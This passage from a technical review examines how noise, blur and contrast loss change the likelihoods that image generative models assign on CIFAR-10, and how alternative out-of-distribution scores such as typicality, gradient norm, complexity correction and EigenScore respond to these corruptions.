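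Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticize defining out-of-distribution data as any data from a different distribution, because this can lead people to think that progress on one kind of shift covers the others. They instead distinguish transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions, and offer a template for stating which shifts a piece of research covers, which is less demanding than a full list of alternatives. Noisy copies of CIFAR-10 photographs fit most naturally under transformed distributions. Others can check a claim that a detector catches Gaussian noise at severities 3 to 5, but the claim gives no guarantee about faults outside that range.

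## How noise, blur and other corruptions change the likelihood

A likelihood threshold can catch a corruption only if the corruption lowers the likelihood the model assigns to images. Noise lowers it sharply, even when the noise is too faint to see. Blur and loss of contrast usually raise it, so a threshold is less likely to flag a blurred photograph than the sharp original. The same thing happens in a model simple enough to work out by hand, with no neural network and no training error.

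### Three frequencies

One can build any image by adding up wave patterns, from coarse ones that span the whole picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. Let x_k be the strength of pattern k. Suppose that each strength varies independently from photograph to photograph, following a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v_k. The negative log-likelihood of a photograph is then

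$$-\log p(x) = \frac12 \sum_k \frac{x_k^2}{v_k} + \frac12 \sum_k \log(2\pi v_k).$$

The second sum is the same for every image, so only the first matters when comparing images. Its average over a set of images is

$$\frac12 \sum_k \frac{\mathbb{E}[x_k^2]}{v_k},$$

and a higher cost means a lower likelihood. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

For clean photographs, the average of x_k² is v_k, so each pattern's term in the negative log-likelihood, x_k²/(2v_k), averages half a nat. Independent noise of variance σ² raises the average of x_k² to v_k + σ², which adds σ²/(2v_k) to the term's average. Blur multiplies each strength x_k by a gain g_k between 0 and 1, so the term averages g_k²/2. Contrast loss does the same with one gain for all patterns.

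The example uses three patterns with variances 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The noise in the table has variance 0.01, the blur has gains of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and the contrast loss halves the strength of every pattern.

| Images | Coarse pattern | Middle pattern | Fine pattern | Total cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Noisy | 0.505 | 0.55 | 1.0 | 2.055 |
| Blurred | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.005 | 0.63 |
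| Half contrast | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

About 90% of the increase in negative log-likelihood from noise comes from the fine pattern, which holds less than 1% of the variance in clean images. Blur can lower the negative log-likelihood by at most half a nat for each pattern it weakens, because the squared term cannot be negative, but noise can raise it without limit.

A likelihood-based detector may completely miss images from a camera that is both noisy and out of focus. In this example, the blur lowers the average negative log-likelihood by 0.87 nats, and adding noise of variance 0.0157 to the blurred images raises it back to 1.5 nats.

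Natural photographs resemble the three-pattern example because their power falls with frequency, roughly as the inverse square. In a picture 32 pixels across, a pattern with 16 cycles has about 1/256 of the power of a pattern with one cycle. Pixel noise has equal power at every frequency, so it exceeds the power of the fine patterns first. Fine patterns are also the most numerous, since about three-quarters of the patterns in a square image lie in the top half of the frequency range.

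### From static to flat colour

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, ran an early controlled test on real models. They started with pure noise, 32 pixels on a side, and replaced each square block of pixels with its average colour, doubling the block width from one pixel until a single block covered the whole image. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 assigned steadily higher likelihoods as the blocks grew, and PixelCNN++ behaved in much the same way. None of the images depicted anything, so content cannot explain the rise.

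However, averaging both makes neighbouring pixels match and pulls every colour towards mid-grey. Single random values have a standard deviation of about 74 brightness levels, but averages over blocks 16 pixels wide have a standard deviation of less than 5. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of smoothing from that of heavy contrast loss. Serrà and colleagues wanted to vary complexity as a whole, and both changes reduce it.

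Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, made similar changes to real CIFAR-10 photographs, averaging some over blocks and adding noise to others, and tested five kinds of normalizing flow on them. As the photographs became simpler, their codes moved towards the centre of the bell curve, where codes are more probable. In the three flows whose stretching term can vary from image to image, that term also rose.

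Serrà and colleagues measured each image's complexity by compressing it losslessly and counting the bits per value. They compared this measure with log-likelihood across 12 datasets, from flat colours to random noise. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was between −0.90 and −0.96, depending on the model and the compression format. For models trained on pictures of clothing, it was weaker, between −0.75 and −0.78.

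PixelCNN++ gave flat colours an average score of 0.25 bits per dimension, house numbers 1.19, CIFAR-10 test photographs 2.21 and pure noise 8.22. Noise scored slightly worse than the 8 bits per dimension of a model that has learned nothing.

The three-pattern model can't account for the gap of nearly 2 bits between photographs and flat colours, because removing all detail in that model saves at most half a nat, or 0.72 bits, per value. PixelCNN++ can save more because it adjusts its predictions to each image. Where the earlier pixels are alike, it can predict the next one within a very narrow range. If that range shrinks in proportion to the contrast, halving the contrast saves about one bit per value, at least until the range nears a single brightness level.

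Serrà and colleagues suggest that file size could replace the likelihood with almost the same detection results. This is true for house numbers, where PNG size alone gives an AUROC of 7.7% and Glow's likelihood gives 8.3%. For traffic signs the AUROCs are 35.6% and 60.9%, so the likelihood also reflects something other than compressibility. The correlation across datasets makes the two measures look more alike than this because it includes extremes such as flat colours and static. They use the difference between the two measures as a corrected detection score.

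### Changing pixels by one brightness level

Li and Kluger (2022), in *Autoregressive Generative Modeling with Noise Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, tested how faint noise affects the likelihood of CIFAR-10 images. They changed colour values by one brightness level, up or down at random, which people can hardly see. In one test each value had a 50% chance of changing, and in the other every value changed. The table gives bits per dimension, so higher numbers mean lower likelihood.

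| Model | Clean | Half the values changed | All values changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDM, a diffusion model (bound) | 2.49 | 3.75 | 3.97 |
| Sparse Transformer, autoregressive | 2.80 | 3.82 | 3.98 |
| PixelCNN++, autoregressive | 2.92 | 3.84 | 4.01 |
| DenseFlow, a normalizing flow | 2.98 | 3.80 | 4.02 |
| Li and Kluger's network, ordinary training | 2.91 | 3.83 | 3.99 |
| Same network, noise-conditional, variance-exploding | 2.87 | 3.75 | 3.95 |
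| Same network, noise-conditional, variance-preserving | 3.20 | 3.62 | 3.91 |

With every value changed, the PixelCNN++ score rises by 1.09 bits per value, or about 3,350 bits per image. That is roughly the advantage that house numbers had over CIFAR-10 photographs under Glow. (PixelCNN++ scores clean photographs at 2.92 here and at 2.21 in the work of Serrà and colleagues, so absolute values from the two papers are not comparable.)

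A score of 2.92 bits is equivalent to choosing among about 7.6 equally likely brightness levels, but it is an average, and the scores of individual pixels vary widely. In a blank white background, a model may give the correct level a probability of 99%, which is a score of about 0.01 bits. If the next level down has a probability of 0.4%, darkening the pixel by one level raises its score to about 8 bits.

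Li and Kluger read the result as a sign that the learned densities are brittle and put too much weight on detail that hardly affects what an image shows. Sparse Transformer beats the older PixelCNN++ by 0.12 bits on clean images but by only 0.02 bits when half the values change. They conclude that much of the recent progress in likelihood came from predicting the last bit of each colour value more accurately.

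The rise in bits is less of a fault than the word "brittle" suggests, because a lossless code has to store random changes that it cannot predict. Somebody who knew about the noise could store the clean image with PixelCNN++ at 2.92 bits per value and use one more bit per value to record the direction of each change, for a total of 3.92. PixelCNN++ needs 4.01 bits with no information about the noise. A better code might need fewer than 3.92, but the small difference suggests that much of the increase comes from real randomness in the images. Even an exact density of clean photographs should give noisy ones a lower likelihood, as in the three-pattern example.

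Li and Kluger also tried to make the likelihood less sensitive by using noise-conditional training, in which the network receives a noise level as an extra input and learns to predict images at many noise levels, including clean images. They tested the trained network with the noise level set to zero. The variance-exploding version adds noise to the image, while the variance-preserving version also fades the image as the noise grows.

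Changing every value raised the variance-preserving version's score by 0.71 bits, compared with 1.08 under ordinary training. Most of this difference arose because the version scored clean images worse than ordinary training did, by 0.29 bits, while its score on noisy images was only 0.08 bits lower. The variance-exploding version kept a good score on clean images, but changing every value still raised its score by 1.08 bits.

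The gain was clearer on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. Ordinary training gave 2.25 bits on clean images and 4.35 with every value changed, while the variance-preserving version gave 2.48 and 3.67. Li and Kluger still describe their models as "by no means robust". Under ordinary training, one-level noise adds about twice as many bits for faces as for CIFAR-10, as the formula σ²/(2v_k) predicts if the face images have weaker fine detail.

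### Likelihood and accuracy on corrupted images

Corruption can lower a classifier's accuracy while raising the likelihood, even when the same model is used to classify images and compute their likelihood. In *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021) trained a diffusion model that takes a class label as an extra input. To classify an image, they computed its likelihood p(x|y) under each of the ten CIFAR-10 labels and chose the label that gave the highest value. This correctly classified 95.0% of clean test images, close to the 95.4% of a conventional network.

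They then ran the classifier on a random tenth of CIFAR-10-C and plotted accuracy and likelihood for each corruption and severity. Blur and other corruptions that remove fine detail, such as fog and JPEG compression, lowered accuracy but raised the likelihood. Gaussian noise quickly lowered the likelihood. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that this happens because the power spectrum of natural images falls with frequency, the same mechanism as in the three-pattern example.

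Noise produced the opposite mismatch. The diffusion classifier averaged 76.2% accuracy on all corruptions and 75.7% without the three noise corruptions. If these averages cover the benchmark's fifteen main corruptions, its accuracy on noise was about 78%, slightly better than on the rest. The same arithmetic gives about 51% on noise for the conventional network, which did better than the diffusion classifier on the other corruptions, at 80.2%.

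The classifier can cope with noise because it only compares labels. Its choice between "cat" and "dog" depends on the difference

$$\log p(x \mid \text{cat}) - \log p(x \mid \text{dog}).$$

If noise lowers the log-likelihood by 3,000 bits under both labels, the difference between the two stays the same. A threshold on the overall likelihood would therefore reject many noisy images that this classifier labels correctly and accept blurred ones that it gets wrong. This is a serious problem for anyone who, like Averly and Chao, defines outliers by the classifier's mistakes.

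The three-pattern model wrongly predicts the effect of averaging two unrelated photographs, as in a double exposure. Averaging halves the variance of every pattern, so it should halve the penalty and raise the likelihood. Zimmermann and colleagues blended 500 pairs of photographs, and on average the diffusion model gave the blends a lower likelihood than the originals. A double exposure has less contrast than either photograph, but it contains the edges of both. Ethan Fetaya and others had earlier found that blends scored higher than the originals, so the result seems to depend on the generative model.

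### What the most probable images look like

Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, blurred photographs of faces by up to 50 pixels and measured their likelihood under a diffusion model. Blur always raised the likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more. The likelihood also had a 97% correlation with how small the image's PNG file was. But they calculated this correlation over 1,344 images, six in seven of them blurred, so the blur itself probably accounts for much of it.

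They also built a sampler to find images of unusually high density. It starts from a partly noised image and removes the noise in a way that leads to a more probable image than ordinary sampling would. Heavy noise tended to produce blank images, moderate noise produced cartoon-like drawings, and light noise produced blurry photographs. The training data contained no cartoons. On CIFAR-10, the researchers compared each result with 512 ordinary samples from the same starting point, and none was more probable.

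This result fits an earlier finding on real drawings. *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models* (2022) reports that DenseFlow, trained on ImageNet photographs, assigns very high likelihood to sketches and artistic renditions.

In *Devil is in the Details*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2025) changed the sampling equation so that a generated image would reach a chosen log-density, and found that images with higher density had less detail. Because they set the density themselves, this is stronger evidence of a link than a correlation would be. On a model that generates ImageNet images 512 pixels wide, the correlation between negative log-density and PNG size reached 84%. The correlation was highest when they measured density at a moderate noise level rather than on nearly clean images.

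Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, trained a network that gives the log-density of an image directly. They applied it to 50,000 greyscale ImageNet test photographs, each 64 pixels wide. The most probable photographs showed small objects on blank backgrounds, and the least probable had dense texture. A flat grey image scored above the example photographs, and pure noise scored below them.

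The network's density for the most probable photograph was about 10^14,000 times its density for the least probable, a difference of more than 11 bits per pixel over 4,096 pixels. In the models Li and Kluger tested, one-level noise lowered the log-likelihood of CIFAR-10 images by about one bit per value. The two figures come from different kinds of model, and the 11 bits separate the most and least probable photographs, but the comparison suggests why a corruption can lower the likelihood of every photograph and still be hard to detect. For example, a noisy picture of an aeroplane in an empty sky may still be more probable than a clean picture of a hedge.

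Guth and colleagues also varied contrast and brightness separately, multiplying each image by a number to change its contrast and adding a number to change its brightness. Higher contrast lowered the density, while brightness had almost no effect. A likelihood threshold would therefore probably miss most changes in brightness, one of the fifteen main corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, even if it detected noise well.

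Guth and colleagues warn that preprocessing choices, such as the method of shrinking images, can also change published likelihoods by half a bit per dimension or more. Some methods smooth an image before shrinking it, and others do not. Replacing the software that resizes a camera's pictures could therefore shift every score by about half as much as one-level noise does, even if the camera is working properly.

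### Explanations for the bias

The experiments consistently show that simple images get high likelihood, but researchers explain this differently. According to Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, work in 2020 by Polina Kirichenko and others showed that flows rely heavily on local features and correlations between nearby pixels. On this account, an image with similar neighbouring pixels gets a high likelihood whatever it shows. Blur makes neighbouring pixels more similar, while noise makes them less so.

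Osada and colleagues object that the design of flows cannot be the whole cause, because PixelCNN shows the same bias and is built differently. This is evidence against an explanation specific to flows, but not against one based on pixel correlations. In the three-pattern model, the variances v_k are equivalent to the correlations between pixels at each distance. That model has no network, yet noise, blur and contrast loss move its likelihood in the observed directions.

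Diffusion models make it possible to see at which noise levels the bias arises. The network is trained to predict noise added to images at many levels, and its errors at all levels together give a bound on the log-likelihood. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Goodier and Campbell, 2023) measured the error at each level. At low noise levels, the network has to separate faint noise from the image's texture, which is easier when the image is smooth. For a model trained on clothing, handwritten digits had smaller errors than clothing at low levels but larger ones at high levels. With CIFAR-10 and house numbers, however, the house numbers had smaller errors at all levels, so the bias can extend beyond low noise levels.

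Kamkari and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for why a model trained on CIFAR-10 gives images of house numbers a high density but never generates them. This can happen if the house numbers occupy a very small volume, which can hold little probability even at high density. The researchers expect such a small volume when images have a low intrinsic dimension, meaning that they can vary in only a few independent directions.

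Their example is a mixture of two clusters in three dimensions. The main cluster is wide in two directions, with standard deviation σ, and thin in the third, with standard deviation ε. The other cluster is wide in only one direction and holds a tiny share δ of the probability. Comparing the densities at the two centres gives

$$\frac{p(\text{small cluster})}{p(\text{main cluster})} = \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon}.$$

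With σ = 1, ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.001, the small cluster is ten times as dense as the main one, although only one sample in a thousand comes from it.

This explains how a model can give high density to images that it never generates, but not why the density is high for images of house numbers. Kamkari and colleagues accept this limitation and treat the work on local pixel correlations as a complement to their own. Intrinsic dimension also doesn't explain well why reducing contrast raises the likelihood, because halving the contrast of every photograph shrinks the set of photographs without changing the number of directions in which they can vary.

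The evidence on dimension is mixed. Guth and colleagues measured how many directions of variation a photograph has at a given scale and found that more probable photographs have fewer, as the geometric account predicts. But in *Devil is in the Details*, Karczewski and colleagues tested a measure of intrinsic dimension called FLIPD and found that its correlation with PNG size was only 29%, while density's was 84%. If complexity drives the likelihood, FLIPD captures little of that complexity on that model.

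The work of Guth and colleagues also weakens a premise of the argument that noise pushes an image off a thin surface, namely that the surface has few dimensions, such as 30. They found that at many scales some photographs have very few directions of variation and others have nearly as many as they have pixels. Light noise may therefore leave a densely textured photograph among images already plausible under the model, while the same noise makes a smooth photograph stand out.

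The remaining explanation is model error, which Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath blame for the house-number result. Guth and colleagues ran a relevant test by training two networks on separate, non-overlapping sets of images. With 100,000 training images per network, the two gave nearly the same log-density to each image, so the scores depend little on which photographs were in the training set.

Guth and colleagues acknowledge that two networks with the same design can still share an error. They think a large shared error is unlikely because their model's average score on test photographs is close to the best published values. But an average over real photographs is a weak check on the density the model assigns to other images. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath argue that a model can be badly wrong about impossible images while barely worsening that average. The comparison of the two networks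 also used photographs from the two training sets, not corrupted copies, so it doesn't show whether the networks would agree on blurred photographs.

The result for contrast loss can occur without model error. The three-pattern model's density is exact, and it is highest for a flat grey image, where every pattern has zero strength, even though the distribution would almost never produce that image. It is unknown whether the true density of photographs also peaks at flat images.

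## How other detection scores respond to corruption

Researchers have proposed many scores other than likelihood for detecting out-of-distribution inputs with a generative model. Most were meant to fix the house-number result, but some also respond to blur and contrast loss, which tend to raise an image's likelihood. The three-pattern model, with variances of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, predicts much of their behaviour. The calculations below use the same noise, blur and contrast loss as before.

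### Flagging both extremes

The typicality test scores an image by how far its negative log-likelihood is from the training average, so it can flag both noise and blur. How well it does so depends on how much clean images differ from one another.

Suppose the log-likelihoods of clean and corrupted images follow normal distributions with the same spread but different averages. Let A be how far a random corrupted image's negative log-likelihood lies from H, and B the same for a random clean image. The corrupted image gets the more suspicious score when A² > B², which means (A − B)(A + B) > 0. The two factors are independent, and each is positive with probability a, the AUROC of the plain likelihood. They have the same sign with probability

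$$a^2 + (1-a)^2,$$

which is therefore the AUROC of the typicality test. A likelihood AUROC of 20% becomes 68%. Reversing the likelihood would give 80%, but the detector would then miss noise.

This formula fits some measurements very well and others less well. Bomatter and colleagues scored all 19 CIFAR-10-C corruptions with their continuous flow, pooling the five severities. The likelihood had an AUROC of 20% on Gaussian blur and 19% on contrast loss, and typicality had 68% and 69%, as the formula predicts. Typicality had an AUROC of only 48% on fog, where the formula predicts 56%, and 44% on JPEG compression.

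Typicality's AUROC can fall below 50% when likelihoods vary less among the corrupted images than among the clean ones, but not when the spreads are equal. Bomatter and colleagues describe the same problem with celebrity faces, where typicality had an AUROC of 42% for separating the faces from CIFAR-10 photographs. CIFAR-10 contains both very simple and very busy pictures, so its own photographs are often far from H. When Bomatter and colleagues mixed CIFAR-10 with house numbers, the images rated least typical were mainly CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds. Typicality looked nearly perfect in the earlier example with 3,072 independent values because all the clean inputs in that example have about the same likelihood.

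Density of states estimation (DoSE) extends the idea to several statistics. For a flow, these are the log-likelihood and the two terms that sum to it. DoSE estimates how common each value is among training images and flags images whose values are rare, so it can detect a change in one term even if the other term cancels it out. Over the 19 corruptions, DoSE averaged 78%, against 69% for typicality and 59% for the likelihood.

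### The gradient norm

Another score is the length of the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the image,

$$G(x) = \left\lVert \nabla_x \log p(x) \right\rVert.$$

This score measures how steeply the log-density changes around x. The rationale is that training images should lie in regions that hold a lot of probability, where the density changes slowly, and not on a narrow peak or a steep slope. Viviers and colleagues call this score typicality, but it differs from T.

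They trained Glow and their own CovariateFlow on clean photographs only, then compared the 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 test images with each of the 95 corrupted test sets. During training they also penalized large gradients, minimizing

$$-\log p(x) + \alpha \left\lVert \nabla_x \log p(x) \right\rVert,$$

with α set to 2 for Glow. For comparison they ran several detectors based on reconstruction, two of which used a diffusion model. The table gives AUROCs in percent, at severity 1 and then at severity 5.

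| Model and score | Gaussian noise | Gaussian blur | Contrast loss | Average, all corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, likelihood | 100 → 100 | 44.3 → 5.2 | 39.2 → 2.2 | 57.7 |
| Glow, gradient norm | 0.0 → 0.5 | 55.4 → 85.5 | 60.4 → 91.2 | 41.6 |
| Glow, combined | 100 → 100 | 48.7 → 82.0 | 49.6 → 91.0 | 69.3 |
| CovariateFlow, likelihood | 100 → 100 | 42.1 → 4.4 | 31.2 → 0.5 | 58.3 |
| CovariateFlow, gradient norm | 7.0 → 0.1 | 56.1 → 89.5 | 63.3 → 91.1 | 45.5 |
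| CovariateFlow, combined | 99.5 → 99.8 | 50.1 → 89.4 | 55.3 → 95.9 | 74.9 |
| Diffusion, from step 20 | 75.6 → 99.6 | 48.7 → 95.1 | 48.2 → 45.0 | 67.5 |
| Diffusion, from step 150 | 53.7 → 73.5 | 50.7 → 98.8 | 50.1 → 50.2 | 63.1 |

With both flows, the likelihood caught all the noise and ranked blur and contrast loss backwards, while the gradient norm did the opposite. Viviers and colleagues therefore combined them into a normalized score distance,

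$$\text{NSD}(x) = \left|\frac{\log p(x) - \mu_L}{\sigma_L}\right| + \left|\frac{G(x) - \mu_G}{\sigma_G}\right|,$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each quantity on clean images. The combined score caught noise as well as strong blur and strong contrast loss. At the mildest severity it still could not tell blurred photographs from clean ones.

CovariateFlow's combined score has an average AUROC of 74.9%, but its practical use is limited. At a threshold that classifies 95% of one group correctly, it misclassifies 61.7% of the other on average. With Glow, the combined score's average AUROC was only 52.2% on fog and 47.0% on elastic distortion. Viviers and colleagues recommend plain likelihood for anyone who expects only noise, and the combined score with CovariateFlow for everyone else.

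The combined score could detect some corruption that a two-sided test on the likelihood alone might miss. In the earlier example, noise cancelled the effect of blur on the average log-likelihood, which would leave a typicality test little evidence of corruption. However, the average squared gradient norm rises from 111 to 163, and the second term of the NSD could detect this increase.

For a single corruption, the gradient may add little. The formula for typicality converts Glow's likelihood AUROCs at the strongest blur and contrast loss from 5.2% and 2.2% to 90% and 96%, which are higher than the combined score's 82.0% and 91.0%. The main comparison has no two-sided likelihood score to check these figures against, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement comes from the gradient and how much from treating both very high and very low likelihoods as anomalous.

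Viviers and colleagues repeated the experiment on 64×64-pixel photographs from 200 ImageNet classes, with 15 corruptions. The combined score averaged 64.5% with Glow and 72.3% with CovariateFlow, close to the CIFAR-10 results, but Glow's likelihood fell to 36.2%. They attribute the fall to the ImageNet set having fewer noise corruptions, but noise makes up almost the same share of both sets, three of 15 corruptions in the ImageNet set and four of 19 in CIFAR-10-C. Glow's likelihood also averages 57.4% over the 15 main corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, so most of the fall must have a cause other than the mix of corruptions, perhaps the larger images or a poorer fit.

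### Which way the gradient norm points

The reversal in the table is puzzling, because in the three-pattern model the gradient norm moves in the same direction as the negative log-likelihood. Its average square is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[G(x)^2\right] = \sum_k \frac{\mathbb{E}[x_k^2]}{v_k^2}.$$

For clean images this is 1 + 10 + 100 = 111. Noise raises it to 212, blur lowers it to 4.5, and contrast loss lowers it to 28. A detector that flags large gradients should therefore catch noise and miss blur, as the likelihood does. The pattern in the table is instead what a detector that flags small gradients would produce.

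The description of the gradient score doesn't specify whether high or low values count as suspicious, and the paper's wording could support either reading. Viviers and colleagues write that the gradient makes severely noisy images look more typical than clean ones. If large gradients count as suspicious, as is usual, that would mean noise made the gradient smaller. But they also write that the combined score responds to all deviations, "rather than only being lower in score". That would make sense if low values of both the gradient norm and the likelihood had counted as outliers when each was used separately.

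Their detailed results favour the second reading. When the gradient norm for Glow is reversed, its AUROC falls from 44.6% at severity 1 to 14.5% at severity 5 on Gaussian blur, and from 39.6% to 8.8% on contrast loss. The likelihood's AUROC shows nearly the same decline. The reversed gradient norm has an average AUROC of 58.4% over all 19 corruptions, and its AUROCs on them correlate at 0.94 with the likelihood's. The clearest exception is JPEG compression, where the likelihood has an AUROC of 42.4% and the reversed gradient norm 15.7%. A plausible reason is that the gradient norm gives even more weight than the likelihood to the finest patterns, which JPEG compression removes first.

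In *EigenScore*, Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the length of a diffusion model's noise predictions, which are proportional to the gradient of the log-density of noised images. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, the predictions were shorter for house numbers than for CIFAR-10 photographs. House numbers are smoother, so this also agrees with the three-pattern model, although the comparison used a different dataset rather than blurred copies of the same photographs.

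Noise may actually have lowered the gradient norm in these flows. The training penalty altered the gradients around clean images, and a log-density that falls steeply between a clean image and its noisy copy can still be fairly flat at the noisy copy. Computing the raw norms with the released code would show whether noise lowered them. If the score's direction is only a convention, the gradient norm mostly repeats the information in the likelihood, and it appears to detect blur well because low norms are flagged. The combined score uses distance from the mean, so it is the same either way.

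### Correcting for complexity

Serrà and colleagues subtract the length of the compressed image from the model's own code length:

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x),$$

where L(x) is the size in bits of, for example, a PNG file. House numbers are easy for the model but also easy for PNG, so the subtraction removes much of their advantage. High values of S are suspicious.

Noise raises both terms, so its effect on S depends on which one grows faster. Suppose the generative model predicts each pixel value with a typical error of m brightness levels and the compressor with a typical error of c. If the errors are roughly Gaussian and both codes adjust to noise of standard deviation σ, the change per value is

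$$\Delta S = \tfrac12 \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{m^2}\right) - \tfrac12 \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{c^2}\right).$$

Adding noise raises S if the model predicts fine detail better than the compressor does, and lowers S if the model predicts it worse. With c = 6 and σ = 4, S rises by 0.90 bits per value for a sharp model with m = 2, so noisy images look more suspicious than clean ones. For a model with m = 12, which reproduces only the coarse picture, S falls by 0.19 bits per value, or about 580 bits over a CIFAR-10 image, so noisy images look less suspicious than clean ones. A model that can't widen its predictions when an image is noisy needs more bits to encode the noise than these figures assume, which raises S.

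Viviers and colleagues tested this score with a variational autoencoder whose training steers it towards content. On Gaussian noise its AUROC was about 10% to 12% at every severity, and on speckle noise it averaged 8.3%. Autoencoders tend to lose fine detail when they compress an image, so these low AUROCs fit the case in which m is larger than c. On impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, the AUROC was 92.4%, so the Gaussian approximation doesn't cover every kind of noise. On shot noise the AUROC jumped from 21.2% at severity 4 to 80.4% at severity 5, which is hard to explain.

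On corruptions that simplify an image, S did much better than the likelihood usually does, averaging 69.1% on Gaussian blur, 80.4% on contrast loss and 96.5% on pixelation. PNG stores repeated blocks of colour in very few bits, so L(x) probably falls much further than the model's code length when an image becomes blocky. Over all corruptions, S averaged only 57.2%, no better than Glow's likelihood, though the two scores did well on nearly opposite kinds of corruption.

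One can also read S as a likelihood ratio with the compressor as the alternative distribution. The score then flags images that PNG compresses well but to which the trained model assigns low likelihood. Grainy images don't fit this description because PNG can't compress grain.

The correction can also worsen the detection of new content. With PNG and the continuous flow used by Bomatter and colleagues, it lowered the AUROC for house numbers from 17.9% to 7.7% when the model had trained on celebrity faces, but raised it from 10.5% to 78.2% when the model had trained on CIFAR-10.

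### Background models and likelihood regret

In 2019, Jie Ren and others proposed comparing the model with a second one, p₀, trained on noise-perturbed copies of the same data. The second model should learn generic background features but lose what is particular to the training images, so that

$$R(x) = \log p_0(x) - \log p(x)$$

cancels the background. High values are suspicious.

In the three-pattern model, adding noise of variance 0.01 gives the background model variances of 1.01, 0.11 and 0.02. Apart from a constant, R then averages 0.30 nats for clean images, 0.56 for noisy ones, 0.02 for blurred ones and 0.08 for those with half the contrast. By the Neyman–Pearson theorem, R is the best possible test for noise of exactly that strength. It gives the coarse pattern almost no weight, yet still scores blurred images as less anomalous than clean ones. A correction meant to reduce the influence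 of low-level detail can thus make a detector more sensitive to grain. Real networks may behave differently, and neither Viviers and colleagues nor Bomatter and colleagues ran this score on corrupted images. Bomatter and colleagues object that a good background model is hard to construct.

Likelihood regret, which Zhisheng Xiao, Qing Yan and Yali Amit proposed in 2020, avoids the second dataset. It adjusts the trained model to fit the one image under test and measures how much the log-likelihood improves:

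$$\text{LR}(x) = \log p_{\theta(x)}(x) - \log p_{\theta}(x),$$

where θ stands for the original parameters and θ(x) for the adjusted ones. An image that the model already fits well should gain little.

To see the effect of corruption, suppose that many patterns share each of the three variances and that the adjustment can change those variances. If a corruption multiplies the power of a group of patterns by r, the regret per pattern is

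$$\tfrac12\,(r - 1 - \ln r) \text{ nats}.$$

This is zero at r = 1 and positive on both sides, so regret should flag both noise and blur. In the fine patterns, noise doubles the power and adds 0.15 nats of regret per pattern, while blur cuts the power to a hundredth and adds 1.81. Contrast loss adds 0.32 in every pattern. In practice the result depends on what the adjustment can change, since a few training steps might alter how the model treats the coarse picture but not the fine detail. The method also has to retrain the model for every image it checks, and the two groups that tested other scores on CIFAR-10-C did not include it.

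### Scores from a denoiser

Viviers and colleagues' diffusion detectors add noise to an image and measure how well the model restores it. They started the restoration from step 20 or step 150 of 1,000 and compared the result with the input using LPIPS, which measures the difference between images through the features of a pretrained network. When starting from step 20, they also added the squared error in pixel values.

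Starting from step 20, the detector detected most noise above the mildest severity, presumably because the model removes the input's own grain along with the noise the detector added. It also detected strong blur, with an AUROC of 95.1%. Starting from step 150, it was weaker on noise and slightly better on strong blur. The two versions differ in both the starting step and the measure, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

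Neither version detected contrast loss at any severity. Viviers and colleagues suggest that the model determines colours earlier in the restoration, while the image is still very noisy, and that by step 150 it would keep whatever colours the input has.

The three-pattern model explains part of this. Its best denoiser shrinks each pattern by a fixed factor. With added noise of variance 0.01, the average squared difference between the denoiser's output and the input is 0.0240 for clean images, 0.0266 for noisy ones, 0.0209 for blurred ones and 0.0214 after contrast loss. These values agree with the AUROCs just below 50% for mild blur and for contrast loss, but not with the 95.1% for strong blur. A trained denoiser has learned about edges, which the three-pattern model lacks, so it may add sharp detail to a very blurred photograph and make its output differ more from the input.

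DiffPath, a related detector, follows how an image changes along the diffusion path. Bomatter and colleagues cite a test in which its developers used it to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from celebrity faces. The AUROC was 99.9% when they enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to match the faces, but 50.2% when they shrank the faces instead. Enlarging adds blur, so the detector had apparently been responding to the blur rather than the faces.

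Shoushtari and colleagues use the denoiser's uncertainty. Many clean images x could have produced a given noisy image x_t, and the covariance of these candidates is

$$\text{Cov}[x \mid x_t] = \sigma_t^2\, \nabla D(x_t),$$

where D is the ideal denoiser and σ_t the standard deviation of the added noise. Their score, EigenScore, adds up the largest eigenvalues of this matrix, which are the variances in the most uncertain directions, at several noise levels. They argue that it must be larger for outliers, because a denoiser trained on the wrong distribution makes larger errors.

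The argument shows that a denoiser trained on CIFAR-10 does worse on images from another distribution than a denoiser trained on those images. It doesn't follow that the CIFAR-10 denoiser does worse on them than on CIFAR-10, because smooth images are easy for any denoiser. Goodier and Campbell found that a CIFAR-10 model made smaller errors on house numbers than on CIFAR-10 at every noise level. Blurred photographs in the three-pattern model are another counterexample.

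Shoushtari and colleagues tested EigenScore on pairs of datasets, not on corruption. It averaged 86.9% over 12 pairs, with 88.4% for CIFAR-100 images against CIFAR-10 and 82.5% for house numbers. They chose the noise levels for each pair using validation images that included 500 outliers from the dataset to be detected, which a real user would not have. With the same noise levels for every pair, the average was 83.4%.

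How EigenScore responds to grain or blur is therefore an open question. The three-pattern model can't help, because its uncertainty about each pattern,

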